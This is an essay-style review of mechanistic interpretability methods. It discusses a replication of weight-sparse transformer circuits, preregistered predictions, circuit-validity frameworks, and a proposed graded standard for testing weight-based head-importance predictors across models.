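A replication of OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers shows how much a second implementation can add. In the original paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that still did the task. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same prediction error.

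They also reported that the circuits were sufficient and necessary. Replacing everything outside a circuit with its average activity preserved performance, while removing the circuit severely damaged it. They warned that ablation with averages is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful, meaning that it works the way the full model does. They released the weights, the pruned circuits and code for viewing them.

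*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* describes the replication, which someone outside the original team carried out in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The training code closely followed the released code, but the pruning code was new, and the models were trained on short stories instead of Python. The three tasks were also new: choosing a pronoun that matches a name, a simplified IOI task, and deciding whether a sentence ends with a question mark.

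The main result mostly replicated. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the ordinary model on the first two tasks, and the circuits looked interpretable. On the question-mark task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was not as large.

The replication then tested whether the circuits worked like the full models, and found several problems:

- Pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The circuit was over 95% accurate with about 30 nodes (individual neurons or channels), compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.
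- In one pronoun circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the text, although in the full model it attended mainly to the name.
- One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full model.
- Some circuits failed on slightly different prompts. In the simplified IOI task, the pronoun should match the first of two names, and pruning used only pairs of opposite gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender pairs. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 met the performance target, but many of their circuits got almost every same-gender pair wrong.

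The last result arises because, when the names always have opposite genders, a circuit can succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. The full model must do something else, since that rule always fails on same-gender pairs.

These findings don't directly refute the original circuits, because the replication set removed nodes to zero instead of their averages. Zero ablation usually gave smaller circuits, but the replication's author thinks averages might have given more faithful ones, with around 100 nodes even for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues have evidence that at least one of their circuits was informative. It counted open brackets by averaging over the text, so they predicted that the model would make mistakes on very long lists, and the full, unpruned model did.

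The replication therefore casts doubt on the pruning method more than on sparse training. Rerunning only the size comparison would not have revealed this problem. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tests whether individual weights can be understood across the full training data, rather than judging components on one narrow task. The case is a reason not to treat pruned circuits as ground truth for testing a head score just because they perform well.

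### Predictions recorded before the results

Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, the measurements and the analysis before collecting the data. It is especially practical for weight-based scores, because a researcher can publish the complete ranking of a model's heads before anyone ablates one. A benchmark with a private test set, such as MIB, offers similar protection.

Li's seven-model study shows why recording predictions that turn out wrong is useful. Li predicted that induction heads would have strongly asymmetric QK matrices, but in GPT-2 small, asymmetry and induction behaviour had a correlation of −0.50. Without the recorded prediction, a reader would see a clear pattern and not know that the original theory implied the opposite. Some predictions about small models trained under constraints also failed. Forcing QK matrices to be symmetric slowed learning most in models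 with learned positions, the reverse of what Li expected.

The safeguards weren't perfect. Li's plan already explained symmetric induction heads as matching content written by an earlier head, so it could accommodate either result. Li tested that explanation separately by measuring key links. For the failed prediction about symmetry, the reported p-value of 0.004 comes from a one-sided test in the direction of the observed delay. A two-sided test would give 0.008, which leads to the same conclusion. The evidence that the plan came first is the version history of Li's own repository. Authors can alter the dates in such a history, so a registry run by someone else would be more convincing.

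In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) asked whether the strongest directions in a model's weight matrices support reasoning. They fixed a different part of the analysis in advance, choosing which layers to edit before measuring any behaviour. A layer qualified if its singular values fell off steeply enough (a fitted exponent below 2.5) and the ratio of energy in its strongest directions to energy in its weakest was above the model's median. These criteria selected 39 layers across Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-3-Mini.

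They then deleted the strongest 1% of directions and compared the damage with the average from five sets of random directions with matching strengths. Deleting the strongest directions did more damage in all 20 combinations of model and reasoning benchmark, and 18 of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. On a set of school maths problems, deleting these directions from Llama's query and key matrices lowered the score by 25.1 points, compared with 2.6 for a matched random edit.

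Shihab and colleagues chose the layers before seeing the results. Their theorem links concentrated weights to unusually extreme attention scores, but 11 of the 39 layers didn't meet the study's test for applying it. They kept those layers in the behavioural results. If they had chosen layers after seeing the results, they could have dropped those 11 and reported a closer match between theory and behaviour.

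The result supports the choice of directions more than the choice of layers, because the random controls edited the same layers. All four selections are also unbroken blocks of layers near the middle of the model, so a rule based on depth alone might have worked as well. The 20 comparisons involve only four models. Earlier work had also found that deleting the largest singular values badly damages performance, so the prediction wasn't especially risky. A direct test of the selection rule would make the same edits in an equal number of unselected layers, as close in depth as possible to the selected ones, and check whether they do less damage.

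## A replication standard, applied to published predictors

Interpretability researchers have no agreed standard for deciding when a result from one model holds in others. *External Validity*, part of Mechanistic Validity's online framework for judging claims about circuits, states that there is no agreed criterion for when circuits in different architectures match. Sun and Toneva write that the field lacks a precise notion of a valid interpretation. *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) adds that circuits often remain isolated results because researchers share no formal way to express what a circuit computes.

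Several groups proposed partial remedies in 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes judging methods on faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. It concedes that the thresholds for passing may lack theoretical grounding and that testing all five could take too many resources for large studies. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist that includes null baselines, held-out data and stability across random seeds. A toy explanation of the IOI circuit met most of the checklist's criteria but failed the one for multiple initialisations. *Position* (2026) audits ten papers, including the one that mapped the IOI circuit, and argues that authors must disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. Disclosure takes little effort, but it doesn't settle how many models or circuits are needed to support a claim.

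### The criterion for other architectures

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E6 — Cross-Architecture Generalization* is more specific. A mechanism passes if it appears in at least one other model family. For a result from GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium doesn't count. Pythia-160M does, and Gemma-2B is a stronger test because its design differs more. Researchers must report:

- the second family, and how its architecture differs from the first
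- the rule for deciding that components in the two models match
- the match score or behavioural result, next to what chance would produce
- whether they changed the family or only the size

They should also choose the matching rule before attempting the match.

The suggested thresholds are less convincing. One is a Jaccard index of at least 0.4 between the two sets of components. Repeated searches of a single Pythia-1.4B model gave sets of connections with an average index of 0.39, so the model would narrowly miss this threshold when compared with itself. Another is a cosine similarity between weight directions, set at 0.6 on one of the framework's pages and 0.7 on another. Either number means little unless the two models' residual streams are aligned first.

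A weight-based predictor avoids both problems, because testing it doesn't require matching heads between models. The small number of models is a bigger concern. Two successes in two models put the lower bound on the success rate at 22%, so passing this criterion shows that a result holds in more than one family, but not that it is common.

The framework also has a test that a task-free score can't pass, so such a score can at best predict general importance. Mechanistic Validity's *Philosophy of Science* requires two methods to agree more about the same circuit than about different circuits. A task-free score gives the same ranking for every circuit. If that ranking agrees with ablation better on IOI than on comparing years, the score fails the test for comparing years, because its ranking for that circuit agrees more with ablation on IOI.

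### How the framework grades two famous results

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* sorts claims into five tiers: proposed, causally suggestive, mechanistically supported, triangulated, and validated within a stated scope. A claim's weakest kind of evidence determines its tier, so a strong ablation result can't make up for unreliable measurement. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* places most published findings in the second tier.

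| | IOI circuit | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | causally suggestive | triangulated |
| Removal harms the behaviour | pass, but depends on the ablation method | pass |
| Harm is specific to the behaviour | not tested | pass |
| Holds for other prompts | partial | strong |
| Holds in other architectures | not tested | pass |
| Reliability of the measurements | not reported | strong |

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates the external validity of the IOI circuit as weak. Nobody had tested whether the circuit was consistent across seeds, and its reported 87% share of the logit difference had no confidence interval, so the uncertainty could be 2 points or 15.

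The low grade is reasonable, but some details are wrong. The case study correctly gives 87% as what the circuit keeps on its own, but then also gives 87% as the damage from removing the circuit, which is measured in a different experiment. It also treats other architectures as untested, although Tigges and colleagues had already checked the steps of the IOI algorithm in Pythia models up to 2.8B. The framework's own page on architectures describes the circuit as partially validated across models.

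Induction heads do better because the mechanism needs only two kinds of head and researchers can test its predictions with different methods. They have confirmed all six predictions listed in Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of induction heads, including that copying is visible in the OV matrix, that the heads are linked to a previous-token head, and that they appear suddenly during training.

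Even so, the grade looks generous. The tier rules require every condition to be fully met, and induction heads only partly meet the third tier's calibration condition, so read literally, the rules would leave them in the second tier. The mechanism is also less complete than the grade implies. According to *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, an explanation similar to the original one accounted for only 35% of the loss in a small model. A more general version accounted for 89%, because the heads also used information that arrived by other paths.

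The larger gap is that a claim could become "triangulated" without anyone training a second copy of the model. It can meet the third tier's consistency rule with two prompt templates and two ablation methods, and the fourth tier's robustness rule with new prompts. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* list the replication rate across seeds among the facts needed to interpret a score, but the tiers don't enforce it.

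Bali and colleagues argue that circuits from one training run risk being "stochastic artifacts", and urge the field to study more than one copy of a model. In their example, a model is trained on data about a disease, and a circuit found in one copy shouldn't count as evidence about the disease until it recurs in others. Hu and colleagues similarly advise using mechanisms found in models to generate hypotheses about the outside world, which still need their own tests. Neither group specifies how many copies are needed.

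### A graded standard

The standard in the next table is a new proposal that nobody has adopted. Each row gives the minimum evidence for one claim, and the claims broaden from a single circuit to transformers in general. "Works" means that the predictor passes a threshold the researcher fixed in advance, with importance measured by ablation.

| Claim | Circuits | Trained copies | Model families | Independent implementations | Baseline to beat | Result that sinks the claim |
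|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks the IOI heads in GPT-2 small | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | depth and weight norm combined; scores shuffled within layers | no better than the baseline |
| Works for most circuits in GPT-2 small | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | the same, plus importance on ordinary text | success disappears without the heads that the circuits share |
| Works for retrained copies | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | as in the first row, recomputed in each copy | the 95% interval for a new copy includes no advantage over the baseline |
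| Works for a model family | 2 | 10 at each of two sizes, 1 at other sizes | 1 | 1 | as in the first row, recomputed in each model | failure at one size, beyond the variation between copies |
| Works for most models with a design feature | 2 | 10 in one family, 1 in the others | 5 with the feature, 4 without | 1, by a team with its own labels | the same, plus random matrices with the same singular values | failure in any of the five |
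| Works for most transformers | 2 | 10 in one family, 1 in the others | 14 | 1, by a team with its own labels | the same | failure in two families |

Layer number alone reaches an AUROC of 0.68 on the IOI list, so in every row the score must beat depth and norm, not just chance.

Five is the smallest number of circuits that can put the lower bound on the success rate above half, and the predictor must succeed on all five. The higher rows require two circuits with different operations, such as copying a name and comparing years, so that a score can't pass just by detecting copying heads. Two circuits support a claim about those two behaviours only. A claim about "most circuits" in other models requires five circuits there too.

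**Copies.** Ten copies give a usable estimate of how much performance varies between training runs, and ten successes put the lower bound at 74%. The row for a model family requires ten copies at each of two sizes so that researchers can separate the effect of size from that of the seed. PolyPythias already meets this requirement.

If the score fails in one of the five families with the feature, the bound falls from 55% to 34%. The four families without the feature are included to test whether the feature is responsible for the score's success. With five families against four, the two-sided p-value is still 0.032 if there is one small exception to perfect separation.

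Success in all fourteen families would give a lower bound of 81% if the families were independent. With an average correlation of 0.1 between them, they are equivalent to about six independent families, and the bound falls to 61%. At that correlation, one failure would lower the bound to about 52%, and a second would push it below half. If successes were as correlated as the errors Kohli measured in language models, at 0.39, the bound for fourteen successes would be only 27%. A claim about most transformers therefore depends on an assumption about how correlated the families' results are, which nobody has checked.

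**Implementations.** Separate code makes it less likely that one bug affects every result. A bug in a library for computing the norms of low-rank matrices has already affected the composition score, and it led Elhage and colleagues to misunderstand the induction heads in their two-layer model. The last two rows also require new labels, which can expose errors in the old ones.

The confidence level and the requirement of more than half are conventions. At 90% confidence, four successes would be enough to put the bound above half. Which level researchers choose matters less than choosing it before they see the results.

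### Suggesting where to look, or replacing the test

A score used only to choose which heads to test can be useful with much less supporting evidence than one used in place of the tests. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 heads matter for some behaviour, and a shortlist of 100 heads chosen by the score includes 40 of those 50.

Ablating only the shortlist avoids 90% of the tests. The shortlist is very good, since 40 of its 100 heads are important, compared with about five in a random list of the same size. The 60 false alarms do little harm, because ablating those heads shows that they are unimportant. But the shortlist misses ten important heads, and they can't be found from the results for the 100.

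Testing a random sample of the rejected heads can show that the shortlist is incomplete, though it doesn't find all the missing heads. A sample of 100 would include at least one of the missing ten about 69% of the time, and a sample of about 230 would do so 95% of the time. The larger sample brings the total to 330 tests, still only a third of the full number.

The shortlist saves more work when heads have to be removed together, for example when some act as backups for others. A thousand heads form 499,500 pairs, while the shortlist forms only 4,950. Testing only those pairs avoids 99% of the tests and covers 64% of the pairs in which both heads are important.

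Someone who trusted the score, skipped the ablations and deleted the 900 rejected heads to make the model smaller would remove ten heads that the model needs. Counting heads may understate the damage, because one of the ten could be a head that the task mostly depends on, like the single IOI head in the Qwen2.5 models.

A score is good enough for a shortlist if it beat depth and norm in one or two similar models and the researcher tests the listed heads and a sample of the rest. A score that replaces ablation needs all the evidence in the row that covers the model, plus a measured miss rate, because a score can have a high average correlation and still produce a few serious misses.

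### Two published scores against the standard

Merullo and colleagues' decomposed composition score splits heads into components and measures how strongly each component feeds a later head. Li's rotary-phase measure, which applies only to models with rotary positions, is the share of a head's query-key interaction that depends on whether a token at a given distance is behind or ahead. A random head scores 0.5 on this measure.

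| Requirement | Decomposed composition score | Rotary-phase measure |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | IOI, judged from plots, plus a list task that uses the same heads | copying of repeated sequences |
| Trained copies | one of each model | one of each pretrained model |
| Model families | GPT-2, with a partial repeat in Pythia | Pythia and Llama |
| Independent implementations | none known | none known |
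| Baseline | the score without decomposition, but not depth or norm | random matrices and a placebo, but not depth or norm |
| Ablation | components of known heads, and one new candidate | every head in three models |
| Adverse result | no clear component for key links; the new candidate had almost no effect on IOI | no correlation with ablation effects across heads |

The list task gives the composition score some support beyond IOI. The model reads a list of objects, then a second list with one missing, and has to name the missing object. Merullo and colleagues set three components of the S-inhibition heads to values that depended on the right answer's position, which raised accuracy on lists of three from 64% to 86%. This shows that the components can control recall, but because the values were chosen using the answer, it doesn't show that the model normally uses them so well. The task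 also involves the same heads as IOI, so it doesn't count as a second circuit for testing a ranking.

The strongest claim the evidence supports is that this score can identify, from GPT-2 small's weights, which component of a known S-inhibition head carries much of its signal to a name mover. Deletion supported this in three of the four heads. This finding about one model falls short of the table's first row because nobody has reported how well the score ranks all 144 heads. Filling this gap would take little work. A researcher would fix a rule for turning component scores into one number per head, then compare the resulting ranking with ablation effects and with depth.

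The score has been better at finding candidates to test. It pointed to four heads (6.1, 6.2, 6.7 and 8.3) that earlier work had not linked to the attention of name mover 9.9. A follow-up ablation of 8.3, which had the strongest link of the four, showed that this link barely mattered for IOI.

Li used better controls and more models. The rotary-phase measure correlated with previous-token attention at 0.53 in Pythia-410m, 0.42 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.50 in Llama-3-8B. As a placebo, Li computed an imitation of the measure in three models without rotary encoding, and the correlations there were slightly negative and not significant.

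Li's ablations of the rotary part did the most damage in a strong previous-token head each time, but 92% to 99% of heads had almost no effect on copying. These results support the claim that the measure helps to find heads that attend to the previous token in three rotary models from two families. They don't support even the first row's kind of claim about predicting importance. Li reasonably recommends the measure for a first sorting of heads in rotary models and warns that the same statistics can mislead in other designs.

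### The case against a demanding standard

Much of what researchers know about mechanisms in language models came from studying one model closely. They found the IOI, acronym and year-comparison circuits in GPT-2 small. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of copy suppression describes heads in the same model that stop it from repeating a token at the wrong moment. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they rely heavily on earlier knowledge of GPT-2 small, but see their results as a reason to build on such knowledge. If each of these projects had needed ten copies and a second model family before publication, some might never have started. The framework's highest tier also supports studying one model closely, since its only two claims, according to Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, concern toy models that researchers could study almost exhaustively.

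This is a good argument against making replication a condition of publication, but the graded standard doesn't do that. A circuit in one model can be a complete result, but a predictor's main purpose is to work where nobody has mapped the circuit. Depth and breadth can also come one after the other, as with induction heads, where researchers first worked out the mechanism in small models and then looked for it in many others.

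Cost is a more serious difficulty, because most developers release only one trained copy of each model and the largest models are too expensive for outsiders to retrain. Even Bali and colleagues trained only five copies per optimiser at the size of GPT-2 small. A standard that depends on retrained copies will lead researchers to use small models such as Pythia, and a score could pass there but fail in the models that matter most.

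Trott replies that generalisation is just as important even though it is hard to study. He points to Pythia and OLMo 2 as public models that individuals can use, and thinks a full solution will need coordination between institutions. He also notes that a study need not examine every kind of correspondence, so many projects can do without training checkpoints. Some independent checking is already happening. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* tries to reproduce and reconcile three studies of attention heads. But none of this gives researchers ten copies of a frontier model. An honest study of such a model would limit its claim to the released copy and test it there.

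The objection from automation goes further. If software can ablate every head in each new model, nobody needs to predict importance from the weights. This is already practical for models of moderate size. Li ablated all 1,792 heads in three rotary models and ran the whole project on one GPU. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) took a causal protocol used on a Qwen model and repeated it on SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. It screened 352 heads in one and 288 in the other, and found 12 and 17 further heads with measurable effects. Those tests gave direct evidence about the models in question, which is stronger than any lower bound from other models.

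Trott argues that a theory of generalisation would still be worth having. It would explain what makes two models alike or different, which is a goal in itself and a sign of progress. It would also give researchers a vocabulary for organising the large amount of data from automated tests. These are good reasons to want the theory, but they don't show that anyone needs a weight-based score to decide which heads to ablate.

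For a known task in a model of a few billion parameters, the objection is mostly right, and researchers should run the ablations. Predictors are easier to justify for combinations of heads, very large models, and behaviours that nobody has yet written prompts to elicit, because direct tests are impractical there. Automated tests also need checking. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, the first pass in the two new models used a comparison that wasn't properly matched, so its values were only indicative. Ablating heads one at a time would also miss dormant backups, however many models the software covered.
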